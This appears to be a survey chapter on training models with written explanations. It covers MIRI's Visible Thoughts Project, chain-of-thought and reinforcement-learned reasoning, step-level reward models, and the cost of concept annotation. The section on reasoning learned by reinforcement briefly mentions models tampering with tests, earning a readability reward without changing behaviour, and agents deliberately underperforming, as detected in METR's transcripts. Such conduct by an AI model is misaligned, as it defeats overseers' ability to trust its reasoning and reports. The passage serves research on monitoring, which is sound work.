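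Training with explanations gave better calibration than answer-only training on 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five that gained most, the average calibration error was 0.51 after answer-only training and 0.06 with explanations. At least five datasets must have had better calibration but lower accuracy, since accuracy did not fall on only seven. Overall, though, gains in calibration and accuracy were very closely correlated (0.97). Zhu and colleagues attribute this to task difficulty, because harder tasks tended to gain more in both. Part of the correlation is probably arithmetic. If a model is almost certain of every answer, its calibration error is close to the share it gets wrong, so any gain in accuracy lowers the error too.

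*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared the training orders on tasks such as classifying topics and detecting an author's stance. A commercial language model generated 252,507 explanations in Chinese after being given the correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on five tasks for models with three different parameter counts. The model trained to explain first also did so in testing, and the others answered directly.

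| Training | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 73.4% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Explanation, then answer | 61.3% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Answer, then explanation | 68.1% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Separate examples, one loss | 70.5% | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Separate examples, two losses | 77.0% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Only the last method beat answer-only training at every model size, because it keeps long explanations from dominating the loss. When the loss is averaged over all tokens, a two-token answer with a 98-token explanation gets only 2% of the weight. The last method averages over the answer and the explanation separately, then adds the two results. Its advantage was under half a point for the two larger models shown. On tasks absent from training, it raised the smallest model's reading comprehension score from 28.2% to 39.4%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's only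 from 80.8% to 81.4%.

### Training explanations that misdescribe the image

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can judge if an image conveys a message persuasively. Untrained models often took a shortcut. One judged an image of a kitchen persuasive for the message "Make coffee at home" because it had a coffee machine, although people had found the image unpersuasive. Lee and colleagues had four larger models write explanations for 823 labelled images, producing about 5,700 explanations per model. The prompts varied in whether they asked for evidence on both sides or only supporting evidence, and in whether they focused on the whole scene or on details.

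Four smaller models were trained to write an explanation before answering. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on persuasive and unpersuasive images, was between 72.5% and 75.7%, compared with 72.1% to 74.6% after training on answers alone. Training on explanations therefore made little difference to accuracy, but it taught the models to explain themselves without becoming less accurate. The models trained on answers alone lost 5.5 to 9.4 percentage points when asked to explain first.

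In samples from the four sets of training explanations, 98% to 100% led to the stated answer, but only 80% to 86% were grounded in the image. The models that wrote them had been given the answer, so they could justify it whether or not the image contained the evidence. After training, the smaller models' explanations were grounded 79% of the time on average, up from 62%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the training data limited further improvement.

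These percentages come from two language models used in place of human raters. GPT-5 judged whether an explanation led to the stated answer, and agreed with people almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra judged whether an explanation was grounded in the image, and its agreement with people was only moderate (a kappa of 0.42). In a further check, most of GPT-6 Astra's disagreements with people were cases where it rejected an explanation they accepted, so the true figures for grounding may be somewhat higher.

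### Better written or more faithful

Shi and colleagues report that training on explanations improved interpretability, which they measured by having annotators compare different models' explanations for conciseness, completeness, coherence and faithfulness. They counted an explanation as faithful if it fit the input text and the final answer. A model could meet that standard by guessing the answer and then producing a good argument for it, so the measure is closer to what this field usually calls plausibility. The model also wrote these explanations after its answers, and the accuracy figures come from a mode in which it wrote none. The result is evidence that the explanations were better written, but it doesn't show whether they describe what produced the answers. Camburu and colleagues' hand grading has the same limit, since it checked whether an explanation was correct for the sentence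 pair.

Lee and colleagues tested separately whether an explanation fitted the image and the answer, and whether the evidence it cited affected the answer. For the second test, one model turned the explanation into an editing instruction, another altered the image to weaken the cited evidence, and the researchers recorded whether the original answer became less probable. After training on explanations, the explanations fitted both the image and the answer better, but the answers became less sensitive to the cited evidence than those of models without this training. Sensitivity fell most in LLaVA, one of the four models tested.

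The trained models' lower sensitivity may not reflect worse reasoning. Their training explanations mentioned many details, so they may have learned to list minor evidence along with the evidence that mattered. People also judged only about 75% of the image edits successful. Still, after training, the explanations were less useful for finding out what drove a decision, even though they described the image more accurately. Lee and colleagues suggest training models directly for sensitivity, but this would make sensitivity less useful as an independent test of faithfulness.

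## Written thoughts and graded reasoning steps

In a dataset of visible thoughts, a writer records thoughts before each output and uses them to produce it. If a network learned to work this way, a person could read its thoughts before the output appeared and change them to get a different output. In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, offered $1.2 million for a dataset to test this idea.

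### The Visible Thoughts Project

MIRI hypothesized that training language models to produce visible thoughts makes them easier to understand. It might also make them more capable, though this was not the aim.

The dataset was to consist of "dungeon runs", which are transcripts of a text adventure game. In a role-playing game, the dungeon master invents the setting and describes what happens, and the player decides what one character does. Programs such as AI Dungeon already used language models as dungeon masters. MIRI wanted human authors to write transcripts that included the dungeon master's thoughts, which the system's operators would see but the players would not.

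Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, chose this task because language models were already good at English prose and because an introspective author can explain fairly easily why a story should continue in a certain way. Players of the game also wanted stories that stayed coherent over hundreds of exchanges, but the models of 2021 soon lost track of the story. If notes that a model wrote to itself fixed this, other developers would have a reason to adopt them.

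In MIRI's sample, the player's character is a new student at a magical academy under attack by zombies. On the way to breakfast with a roommate, Lior, the character hears a shout, and the player asks what it was. Before replying, the dungeon master works out who knows what. The shout came from Morven, an aggressive first-year student and Fire mage, who has just found a zombie. Lior recognises the voice and knows about the fire magic but not the zombie. Lior therefore says it sounded like Morven and hopes the academy isn't about to burn down. Only the dungeon master's thoughts reveal that a fight with a zombie has begun, so someone who reads just the story would take Lior's reply as a mild joke.

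The format had four kinds of thought. Watsonian thoughts, named after Sherlock Holmes's companion, are about events inside the fictional world, such as that Lior will worry about a fire. Doylist thoughts, named after Holmes's creator, are about the story as a story, such as that the shout is there to introduce the main plot. Authors put facts to remember in square brackets, such as Morven being a Fire mage. They could also add thoughts about the thinking itself, such as the dungeon master noticing that the plot has stalled and needs a new direction.

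Each step of a run was to have about 250 words of thoughts, followed by a passage of about 50 words for the player to read and an action of 2 to 20 words. In MIRI's instructions to authors, the dungeon master then restates the action as part of the story. Authors could add short notes after the passage to record new facts, and after the action to interpret an unclear command such as "get closer".

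### The planned training and its two tests

MIRI planned to retrain an existing language model in two modes. One mode would predict the next thoughts from the recent history of the run, including earlier thoughts. The other would predict the next passage from the history and the new thoughts. If *h<sub>i</sub>* is the history at step *i*, *t<sub>i</sub>* the author's thoughts and *y<sub>i</sub>* the passage, the two losses together are

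$$L = -\sum_i \Big[\log p_1(t_i \mid h_i) + \log p_2(y_i \mid h_i,\, t_i)\Big]$$

In use, the model would write its own thoughts and then pass them to the second mode. This resembles independent training of a concept bottleneck model, except that the second mode also receives the history directly. The history can therefore act as a side channel, and the loss does not force the model to use the thoughts.

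Soares thought the plan needed a model about as capable as GPT-3, and accepted that GPT-3 itself might be unable to use the data. He proposed two signs of success. First, an untrained observer who read the thoughts should be able to predict how the story would develop in the short term, and sometimes explain why something had happened. Second, if the operators disliked a development, they should be able to change the story in a controllable way by editing the thoughts.

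Both tests are more demanding than asking whether the thoughts look sensible. The editing test is also the better check on faithfulness, because editing the thoughts can change the story only if the second mode uses their content. An observer might predict the story even from thoughts that had no effect on it.

### Size, pay and closure

MIRI planned to collect ten runs and then about 100 more, each with around 1,000 steps. It estimated that one run would take about 300,000 words, mostly thoughts, and two months of a skilled author's time, and that 100 runs would take about 30 million words and 20 author-years. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and $1 million for the next hundred, or $10,000 per run. Only Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, or people he appointed would decide which runs were good enough.

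MIRI had tried to build the dataset privately in mid-2021, because it preferred not to publicise work that might make models more capable, but progress was too slow. MIRI thought its main constraint was a shortage of people who could lead projects. The public prize was partly meant to find someone who could organise a pool of writers and might then run other projects.

Each run would fill about 600 pages, while the language models of the time could process only about 2,048 tokens at once. A researcher who had trained such models objected early on that many short, varied runs would teach a model more than a few long ones, and that it would be easier to find people to write them. MIRI replied that long stories are easier to write per step, since an author can start from a premise and improvise, while a story that must end within 100 steps needs careful planning. It also wanted data for future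 models that could process much longer texts, though it said early on that it would gladly pay for shorter runs in proportion to their length. Models gained that ability within a few years, but the researcher was right that it would be easier to find writers for short runs.

By January 2022, MIRI had received the first partial run that met the standard. It had 266 steps, about a quarter of a full run, and MIRI paid its authors $5,320, or $20 a step. In March 2023 MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and cut the rate for new runs to $10 a step. Under the later terms, it paid new authors $100 for a trial of six to eight steps with an outline of the story. If it liked the trial, it paid $50 for five more steps before offering a contract. MIRI stopped recruiting authors in October 2023.

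MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the project was closing. MIRI had hoped to get a new kind of dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but neither happened. It also said that a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful more than two years later. After two and a half years of work by writers and support staff, MIRI did not report a finished dataset or a model trained on one. The announcement gave no total for the steps written, but the writers presumably produced more than the 266, since some of them continued under contract.

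The project therefore never tested the hypothesis. Its closure is evidence that this kind of writing is hard to organise at the price offered, but very little evidence about whether visible thoughts make a model easier to understand. The project may also have had limited attention from senior staff. According to MIRI (2024), the cuts to its alignment research began in late 2020 and 2021, before the public announcement. MIRI had also wanted projects that needed little oversight from its leaders.

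### Can authors report the thoughts behind their text?

The argument for the project assumes that authors can report the thoughts that produce their text. MIRI was unsure how much skill this required and asked for people who were reasonably introspective about their own writing. Writing the thoughts before the passage probably helped. One person who tried adding thoughts to finished text found it much harder than recording thoughts as they came.

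The format may still have distorted what authors recorded. A dungeon master often plans a great deal at the start, acts out of habit for long stretches, and thinks hard only at critical moments. Asking for thoughts at every step could make the thinking look more even than it is. Some of it may not be in words. One prospective author also found that deciding which brackets a thought needed took separate thinking, which interrupted the writing and went unrecorded.

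The two people who wrote the sample run found a partial solution. They took turns, so that whoever wrote the thoughts for a step never wrote its passage. If the thoughts left out something the passage needed, the other writer noticed at once. This gives good reason to believe that the written thoughts contributed to the text. But the person who wrote the passage also had thoughts, which neither writer recorded.

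Training may not depend much on whether the reports accurately describe what the author was thinking. The second mode needs thoughts from which a competent writer could produce the passage, and a well-reconstructed thought may work as well as a remembered one. Accuracy matters more if researchers want to claim that the model reasons as the author did.

Researchers could remove the thoughts from a finished run, ask other writers to invent replacements, and test whether judges can pick out the originals. If the judges failed, it would be unwise to rely on readers to distinguish a model's real reasons from invented ones by style.

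### Can a model learn to write them?

Later work supports this part of the argument more than any other, although most of it concerns problem solving rather than stories. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model with 6 billion parameters on mathematical word problems. The model solved 20.6% of them when it wrote out a solution before its answer, and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. But Hendrycks and colleagues had found that writing out steps lowered accuracy on a different set of mathematics problems, and that many of the steps were illogical.

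In January 2022, two months after MIRI's announcement, researchers at Google reported that sufficiently large models did better on reasoning tasks when prompted to write a chain of thought, a series of short reasoning steps. For those tasks, at least, a model did not need millions of words of specially written thoughts to begin reasoning in text.

A dungeon master's thoughts include plans and secrets as well as deductions. *I Cast Detect Thoughts*, by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, addresses a related problem in Dungeons & Dragons. It models the words the players hear separately from the dungeon master's intention to guide them towards a goal.

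### Will the output depend on the thoughts?

This is the weakest part of the argument for MIRI's design, and how far it holds probably depends on the kind of thought. A thought helps the second mode only if it adds useful information to the history. Suppose the model gives the passage describing Morven as a Fire mage a probability of 0.05 when it sees only the history, and 0.95 when it also sees the thought. The loss on that passage falls from 3.00 to 0.05, so training strongly favors using the thought. Another thought in the sample notes that the player's character is talking to Lior. The model could infer this from the conversation, so ignoring the note would barely increase the loss.

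Editing should therefore work well for thoughts that contain newly invented facts, and less well for thoughts that restate the history or reason from it. Changing "Fire mage" to "Ice mage" would probably change the story, but deleting the reasoning about what Lior knows might change nothing if the second mode can infer this from the history.

Some decisions would also be missing from the thoughts written before the passage. MIRI told authors that the dungeon master didn't have to decide every detail in advance. In one example, the thoughts mention only that a magical creature will appear, and the passage makes it a centaur. A note after the passage records the centaur for later use but doesn't explain the choice.

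The thoughts also don't show what caused them. Even if a story follows from the thought that Morven is a Fire mage, an operator can't see why the model chose fire over ice. Soares acknowledged that the project left the model's internal workings unconstrained, and considered it less ambitious than research that examines those workings directly.

Misleading explanations made Rajani and colleagues' model less accurate, which was already some evidence that written reasoning can affect an answer. But this was an average effect, and many individual answers may not have depended on the explanation.

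### Can readers use them?

The planned thoughts were about five times as long as the passages they produced. An operator could read the thoughts for one story but not for thousands of players at once, so large-scale supervision would need another program to read them. Nobody ran the test with untrained observers, so it is unknown whether ordinary readers would have predicted the stories better.

Readers may also infer too much from the thoughts. When a model writes in the style of a human author, they may assume that it understands the world as the author does. But a model might write that Lior cannot see the zombie and then, a few steps later, have Lior describe it. Such contradictions are easy to spot in a story but harder to spot in a medical report. Asadi and colleagues' model wrote convincing descriptions of X-rays that it had never received.

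### Reasoning learned by reinforcement

By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team were writing long passages of reasoning before their answers (OpenAI hid part of it from users). Their developers arrived at this largely through reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. If *x* is the problem, *z* the written thoughts, *a* the answer and *R* the reward, training tries to increase

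$$J = \mathbb{E}_{(z,\,a)\,\sim\, p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, a)\big]$$

The thoughts *z* do not appear in the reward, so reinforcement learning favours thoughts that lead to correct answers, whether or not a person can follow them. MIRI's plan would instead have trained a model to write thoughts resembling an author's, whether or not the model then used them. Reinforcement learning therefore gives more reason than MIRI's plan to expect the answer to depend on the thoughts, but less reason to expect the thoughts to be readable.

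Even the first expectation has limits. If a model can answer an easy question without writing any thoughts, whatever thoughts it does write will be rewarded as long as they don't prevent a correct answer. The written steps are much more likely to be necessary on a problem that the model can't solve without intermediate results.

Most models also learn from human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so their thoughts are likely to start out in ordinary language. The reward above does nothing to keep them that way. A developer could add a second reward for thoughts that people find clear or acceptable, but the model could earn it by changing what it writes without changing its behaviour. Dembinsky and colleagues raised this problem about optimising any measure of explanation quality.

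Researchers who want to supervise such models often care about monitorability, which is how reliably someone can detect a particular kind of behaviour by reading a model's thoughts. This is narrower than faithfulness. The thoughts might leave out most of what happened inside the model and still reveal a plan to tamper with a test, especially if the model could not carry out the plan without writing it down. They could also describe nearly every decision accurately but omit the one the supervisor cares about.

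Access to written reasoning was key to detecting AI agents that deliberately underperformed, according to *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This supports reading the written thoughts, but it doesn't establish that they are complete.

The image models from Lee and colleagues and from Sharma and colleagues give more reason for caution about faithfulness. Training improved the models' written reasoning but did not guarantee that they based their answers on the evidence.

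If a model often makes an error in its written steps but still gives the right answer, it may be reaching the answer in a way the steps don't show. To count such cases, somebody has to judge each step.

### Step labels

Step labels record whether each step of a solution is correct. Suppose a problem asks how much change Ana gets from $20 after buying four pens at $3 each. A model writes that four pens cost $14, and then that $20 minus $14 is $8. The answer is right because the two errors cancel. A program that checks only the answer would mark the solution as correct, while a person grading the steps would mark both steps as wrong.

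Annotators need a rule for steps that follow from an earlier mistake. If the model had written that $20 minus $14 is $6, the subtraction would be valid but the result would be wrong for this problem. One annotator might mark the step correct and another incorrect. A project can define a correct step as one that follows from the previous steps, or as one that is true of the problem. It can also avoid the question by having annotators stop at the first error. This saves time, but it leaves the later steps unlabeled, and a training program must not treat them as incorrect.

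Developers use step labels to train a process reward model, which estimates whether each step is correct. Let *r<sub>i</sub>* be its probability that step *i* is correct, given the problem and the solution so far, and let *s<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the annotator marked the step correct and 0 if not. The loss is again a cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_i \big[s_i \log r_i + (1 - s_i)\log(1 - r_i)\big]$$

The reward model can then rank several solutions to the same problem, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Ranking requires a single score for each solution, which can be the product of its step probabilities. A solution with nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.20 then scores 0.18, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. But the product also favours short solutions, since five steps at 0.95 score 0.77 and ten score only 0.60. Taking the lowest step probability instead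 avoids this, but then a solution with one doubtful step can score the same as one with many.

The alternative is to train a reward model on answer-only labels, which record whether each solution reached the right result. These labels take little work to produce when a program can check the answer. But they don't locate the error in a wrong solution, and a solution with faulty reasoning gets full credit if its answer is right. Faulty reasoning often leads to a right answer when answers are easy to guess, as on four-choice questions, where random guessing is right a quarter of the time. Step labels should help most on such questions and on long solutions, where the answer alone reveals little about which step went wrong.

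### Automatic step labels

Grading steps takes people who can follow the solution, so developers have looked for ways to generate the labels automatically. A common method uses the answer checker. A model continues the solution from the end of step *i* several times, and a program counts how many of the *m* continuations reach the right answer:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{continuation } j \text{ gives the right answer}\big]$$

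If 80% of continuations succeed from one step and 10% from the next, the second step probably contains an error. A project can label a step as good if any continuation succeeds, or use the fraction that succeed, *v<sub>i</sub>*, as the label.

This measures how likely the model is to succeed from a given point, which is related to correctness but can differ from it. A model may notice that four pens do not cost $14 and correct itself, in which case the false step gets a good label. On a hard problem, the model may fail after a correct step because it can't do the rest. Chance also causes errors. If a correct step leads to the right answer 20% of the time, eight continuations will all fail with probability 0.8<sup>8</sup>, so the method will label about 17% of such steps as bad. Sampling more continuations reduces the errors due to chance, but not the other two kinds.

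The labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations. A stronger model recovers from more mistakes and solves more of the hard problems, so the same step can be labeled bad with one model and good with another. Human graders who check the step against the problem avoid this dependence, though they also make mistakes.

### Correct steps and steps the model used

A step label records whether a step is correct for the given problem, but not whether the model used that step to reach its answer. A model might reach the answer of $8 before writing any steps, then write a flawless calculation. Every step would be correct, but none would have contributed to the answer. Or it might write that the pens cost $14 and still answer $8, because it computed the change without using the written steps. A reward model trained on human step labels would rightly give the first solution a high score,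 since it was trained to judge correctness.

Reinforcement learning with such a reward model should therefore make the written steps more correct. If the answers depend on the steps, they should improve too. But the model can also earn the extra reward by attaching a tidy derivation to an answer it reached in some other way, and step labels alone can't distinguish these two cases.

To test whether a model relies on its written steps, a researcher can change one and let the model continue. If the researcher changes the cost of the pens to $13 and the model answers $7, it used the altered step. If it still answers $8, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have either ignored the step or corrected the error. Better models will correct more of the planted errors, so they may seem to rely less on their reasoning even when they use it more carefully.

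Edits that are not mistakes avoid this ambiguity. They are hard to find in mathematics, because the problem fixes most of the intermediate results. A researcher can change the price in both the problem and the written step, but the model can then get the new answer from the problem alone. Such edits are easier to make in fiction, so MIRI's choice of dungeon runs was a good one for this purpose. If the passage has not yet mentioned Morven's magic, changing fire to ice in the thought leaves nothing for the model to correct. If the story then continues with fire, the model has ignored the thought.

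## How annotation projects are designed and what they cost

MIRI offered $20 for each step of a story written with the author's thoughts, while labeling one concept in one photograph can cost a fraction of a cent. Concept labels are also the easiest annotations to budget for, because annotators answer the same list of questions about every example.

A dataset of *N* examples needs *N* labels if annotators record only the answers, and *N*(*C* + 1) labels if they also record *C* concepts. If *A* people label each example and one label takes *t* seconds, the total working time in seconds is

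$$T = N\,(C+1)\,A\,t$$

If three annotators each label 10,000 images at three seconds a label, the answers alone take 25 hours. Labelling 100 concepts in each image takes another 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. If, for illustration, a crowd worker earns $15 an hour and a specialist doctor $150, the concept labels cost $37,500 or $375,000, compared with $375 or $3,750 for the answers. Skirzyński and colleagues say that so few datasets have concept labels because costs multiply in this way.

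The formula leaves out the work of writing instructions, training annotators and checking their labels. It also assumes that annotators answer every question separately, but many projects avoid doing this.

### Purpose and list of concepts

The purpose of the labels affects how many a project needs and how good they have to be. Training can tolerate some errors if there are many labels. A test set can be smaller, but its labels have to be reliable. If users will correct the model's concepts, they must be able to recognise those concepts, and the list of concepts should cover everything the answer depends on.

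Skirzyński and colleagues simulated the effect of an incomplete concept list. Their models sorted cartoon robots into two types by their body parts, and the concept list named only the six foot shapes that appeared in the training images. In the test images, 40% of the robots had some other foot shape. Even with every listed concept corrected, a standard bottleneck model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. When the list instead distinguished only pointed feet from flat ones, the model classified 91% of the robots with new foot shapes correctly and 93% of the rest. One broad concept worked better here than six exact ones because users can't correct a concept that is not on the list.

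For *COCO Attributes*, Patterson and Hays (2016) needed a list of attributes for 29 kinds of object, including people and pizzas. They collected adjectives and verbs that appeared near the objects' names in *New York Times* articles. They then showed crowd workers two pictures of the same kind of object and asked for words that described only one of them, since a word like "orange" doesn't help tell oranges apart. This produced about 300 terms. The researchers merged similar ones and removed invisible properties, such as "stolen", which left 196.

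A project can also test whether its list of concepts is longer than necessary. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) predicted nine broad groups of skin disease from 48 concept labels, without using the images, and removed the least useful concepts one at a time. They could remove 8 concepts without a detectable loss in average precision, and up to 18 without one in AUC. Removing whole categories did more harm. AUC fell from 0.83 with all the concepts to 0.71 with shapes alone and 0.69 with colours alone.

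Dropping 8 to 18 concepts would save 17% to 38% of the concept labels, but Wermelinger and colleagues warn that finer diagnoses may need more detail. A concept that adds nothing to the prediction may still help a doctor check the prediction. Someone also has to label a sample with the full list of concepts before anyone can tell which ones are redundant.

### SkinCon, a dataset labelled by dermatologists

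The 48 concepts come from *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). Earlier medical datasets had concepts for a single disease, such as melanoma or arthritis, and Daneshjou and colleagues wanted a list that would apply to many skin diseases. Dermatologists already share a vocabulary for describing skin disease, such as "plaque" for a raised area more than 1 cm across but less than 1 cm high. Two dermatologists with five and six years' experience chose the terms with the help of a standard textbook, and both approved every term before labelling began.

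A single dermatologist then ticked the terms that applied to each photograph. Of 3,690 photographs from the public collection Fitzpatrick 17k, 460 were unusable, which left 3,230. The project also labelled 656 photographs from a second collection, in which biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis.

Labeling the 3,230 photographs would take 129 hours at three seconds for each of the 48 concepts, and would cost about $19,000 at the illustrative specialist's rate. But ticking only the concepts present is much faster, because a photograph has between three and four on average. At 30 seconds a photograph, the work would take 27 hours. Daneshjou and colleagues don't report the time or the pay, so we don't know which estimate is closer.

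An unticked box can mean either that the concept is absent or that the annotator overlooked it. The project's first quality check could not detect such omissions because the second dermatologist saw only the concepts already marked. She or he approved 97.6% of them. In a later check, two other dermatologists labelled 956 photographs from scratch and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. If that figure counts unticked boxes, it is only slightly higher than the roughly 93% agreement that someone who ticked nothing would reach.

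Only 22 of the 48 concepts had at least 50 photographs in the main collection. Erythema (redness) had 2,139, while six concepts, including "blue" and "burrow", had five each. Daneshjou and colleagues set the minimum at 50 because simple classifiers, trained to detect a concept from a network's internal values, stopped improving at about that many photographs. Adding the second collection raises the number of concepts that meet this minimum to 25 in the paper's table, but the text gives both 25 and 28.

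They used the 22 concepts to turn an existing skin cancer network into a bottleneck model. The new model's AUC on the second collection was 0.64, compared with 0.60 for the original network. But they also trained the new final layer on other photographs, which may explain the gain. The model learned each concept from 50 photographs that showed it and 50 that did not, so learning all 22 took 2,200 of the roughly 155,000 labels in the main collection.

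Most of the effort therefore goes into finding examples of rare concepts. At the rate in this collection, annotators would need to look through about 37,000 random photographs to find 50 with the label "blue". They could instead search for photographs of diseases that often turn the skin blue, but the concept would then be strongly correlated with those diseases in the training data.

### What one label takes

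A reasonable guess is that an annotator needs three seconds to make a simple judgement. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) reports the average time workers need to decide whether a photograph shows a barking dog, and *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026) timed 187 people who assessed damage to buildings in aerial images. Other studies compare annotation units of different sizes. *What's the Point* (2015) asked crowd workers to look for 20 kinds of object in each photograph and click on those they found, and *Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* (2019) compares the time this took with the time needed to outline objects. *Omni-DETR* (2022) collects earlier measurements of the time needed to draw boxes. *Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images* (2016) had workers label images of stained tissue either as a whole or nucleus by nucleus.

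| Task | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answer one yes-or-no question about a photograph | 1.7 seconds | *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* |
| Assess one building | 1.3 to 2.0 seconds (medians) | *Looks Can be Deceiving* |
| Say which of 20 kinds of object are present | 20.0 seconds | *Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* |
| The same, with a click on each kind present | 22.1 seconds | *What's the Point* |
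| Outline the objects in a photograph, pixel by pixel | 239.7 seconds | *Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* |
| Draw a quick box around one object | 7 seconds | *Omni-DETR* |
| Draw a high-quality box around one object | 35 seconds | *Omni-DETR* |
| Label a whole tissue image | 50 seconds | *Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images* |
| Label the nuclei in a tissue image | 373 seconds | *Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images* |

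Checking for each of 20 kinds of object took about a second, and at that rate the 2,500 hours would fall to 833. That estimate is probably too low for medical concepts, because a radiologist takes longer to rule out consolidation than most people take to spot a cow.

Recording which objects are in a photograph and clicking on them takes only about a tenth longer than recording them alone, while outlining them takes twelve times as long. In just over eight hours, a project could record the objects in 1,464 photographs, record and click on them in 1,325, or outline them in 122. *Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* reports that its method, trained on the clicks, outperformed the alternatives given the same annotation time. Marking rough locations in many images can therefore be more useful than outlining objects in a few.

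Highlighting evidence while labelling text takes less time than doing the two tasks separately, because annotators have to find the evidence anyway to choose a label. In the film review study by Zaidan and colleagues, choosing the label alone took between 28 and 104 seconds per review, depending on the annotator. Adding highlights multiplied the time by 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 for three annotators and by 4.5 for the fourth. Each annotator was 4% to 38% faster doing both tasks together than separately. Project planners should therefore compare the benefit of highlights with the benefit of labelling about twice as many reviews without them.

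The total labour spent on an object can be much greater than the time one annotator takes to label it once. *Satyam* (2018), which describes a system for crowdsourcing image labels, reports that locating an object took 160 person-seconds and outlining one took 599.

### Annotators, instructions and repeated labels

Crowd workers can judge whether a cat is curled up, but labeling a feature such as "telangiectasia" (visible small blood vessels) takes medical training. Patterson and Hays required workers to pass a quiz by finding 90% of the attributes present. They also checked workers who disagreed unusually often with trusted ones. In *What's the Point*, each batch of 50 images included 10 with known answers, and workers had to get at least 8 of those right.

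Paying by the task can hide a low wage. Patterson and Hays raised their rate to 10 cents per task after workers commented on the pay. Each task covered ten objects with 20 possible attributes each. At $15 an hour, 10 cents pays for 24 seconds of work. A fixed price also favours easy examples. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes a scheme that paid 16 cents for any image with one to seven objects, so workers earned 16 cents per object on images with one object and about 2 cents per object on images with seven.

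Written guidelines should define each concept and say what to do when it is hidden or doubtful. SkinCon gave no detailed definitions because dermatologists learn the terms in training. But in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) found that SkinCon's labels record erythema far less often on dark skin than on light skin with the same disease, and they recommend guidelines that describe how colour signs look on dark skin. In *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties* (2026), the most structured of three methods gave the most consistent labels, but it took slightly longer and cost slightly more in pay.

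A pilot reveals unclear instructions while they are still easy to change, and it measures *t*. Zaidan and colleagues tried the task themselves before hiring two students, for whom they wrote more detailed guidelines. They also mixed the tasks they wanted to time, so that practice would not make the later ones look faster. The study of structured methods also found that annotators speed up with experience, so a short pilot may overestimate the cost.

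Having several people label each example reduces random errors. If three annotators are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. The result is the same if a third person is asked only when the first two disagree, which happens for 18% of labels. This reduces the average number of annotators per label from 3 to 2.18, and the total time from 2,500 hours to about 1,820, but the project loses some information about how contentious each concept is. Neither procedure helps when all the annotators make the same mistake. A more expert adjudicator can decide difficult cases, or the annotators can discuss them and revise the guidelines.

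The published dataset should document who the annotators were, how they were trained and paid, and what instructions they followed. It should also list each annotator's labels separately, identified by a code instead of a name. Later users can then compute a majority label and still see where annotators disagreed, which a majority label alone wouldn't show.

### Ways to spend less

The largest saving comes from labelling classes instead of examples. AwA2, a collection of 37,322 animal photographs, has 50 species and 85 attributes. Labelling each species takes 4,250 labels, compared with about 3.2 million for labelling each photograph. Labelling by species loses any record of what is visible in a particular photograph, as the majority vote did for the bird photographs.

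Annotators can also label concepts for only some of the examples. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) trains on a small set of images with concept labels and a larger set with only the answers. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) tests this with concept labels for 10% or 40% of medical images, and fills in the missing labels according to similarity.

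*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) went further, with a budget equal to labelling every concept in 340 images. A pretrained vision model placed similar images close together, and a statistical method spread the labels from labelled images to their neighbours. The table shows the models' F1 scores for predicting concepts. F1 penalises both missed concepts and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

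| Dataset | Share of training images | Ordinary bottleneck, small budget | Spread labels, small budget | Ordinary bottleneck, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 0.71% | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA (faces) | 1.4% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Derma (skin lesions) | 4.8% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CUB (birds) | 7.0% | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Spreading the labels recovered at least half of what the small budget had lost on every dataset. For skin lesions, the ordinary bottleneck did not use the pretrained model, so the result does not show that 340 images are as good as thousands. The saving applies only to training. To measure these scores, Debole and colleagues needed concept labels for 2,000 to 30,000 test images per dataset. Those labels already existed, but a new project would have to pay for its own test set.

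A project can also choose which labels to buy. Patterson and Hays first labelled all 196 attributes for 20,112 objects, with three workers for each label, at a cost of about $7,240. The average object had only nine of the attributes, so they spent most of the money recording that attributes were absent. For later objects, they estimated how likely each attribute was from the labelled objects of the same and related kinds. They would ask about "glazed" for a donut, for example, if enough of the labelled donuts or other foods were glazed. Asking only about the likeliest 10% of attributes reduced the estimated cost per object from 36 cents to 10. The saving was less than 90% because the new tasks paid more per label.

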